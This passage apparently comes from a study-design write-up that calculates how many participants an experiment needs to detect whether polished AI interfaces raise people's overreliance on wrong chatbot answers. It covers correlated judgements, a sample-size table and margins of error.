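One person's judgements are not independent, because someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept another. If each person judges m wrong answers and the correlation between those judgements is ρ, the researchers have to multiply n by:

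1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With eight wrong answers per person and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.4. The group therefore needs 385 × 2.4 = 924 judgements, or about 116 people. Smaller effects need many more:

| Rise in overreliance | Independent judgements per group | People per group | People in six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 385 | 116 | 696 |
| 40% to 48% | 601 | 181 | 1,086 |
| 40% to 45% | 1,531 | 460 | 2,760 |

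The second row is the most relevant to polish, because earlier experiments suggest that looks alone would raise overreliance from 40% to at most about 48%. An experiment with 116 people per group could easily miss an increase that small. Recruiting even 2,760 people is feasible, since Li and Aral recruited 4,927 for their study of AI search.

The assumed correlation of 0.2 seems reasonable given data from Yazan and colleagues, who gave 199 people three right and three wrong answers each. In their analysis of the wrong answers, the variance between people was 1.04, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.15 between one person's judgements of similar questions. The variance between questions was 3.46, more than three times as large, so an experiment with only a few questions could give a result that holds only for those questions. Each question should also appear in every format, so that no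 format has easier questions than another.

The 40% starting point is also an assumption. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted about 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers when they had no reward or feedback. If text already produced that much overreliance, detecting a rise to 90% would take only about 60 people per group, but an interface could increase overreliance by at most 20 percentage points.

Finding no difference would support the view that interfaces need not increase overreliance only if the study were large enough to rule out a meaningful rise. With 116 people per group, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, so overreliance could still have risen from 40% to almost 47%. With 460 per group, the margin would be about 3.5 points, so finding no difference would rule out a rise of 5 points.

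Testing whether letting people inspect the evidence reduces the effect of format needs an even larger sample. Researchers would have to measure the difference between two formats when people can inspect the evidence and when they can't, then compare the two results. Detecting a 10-point change in that difference would take about 232 people per group, or roughly 1,400 in all.
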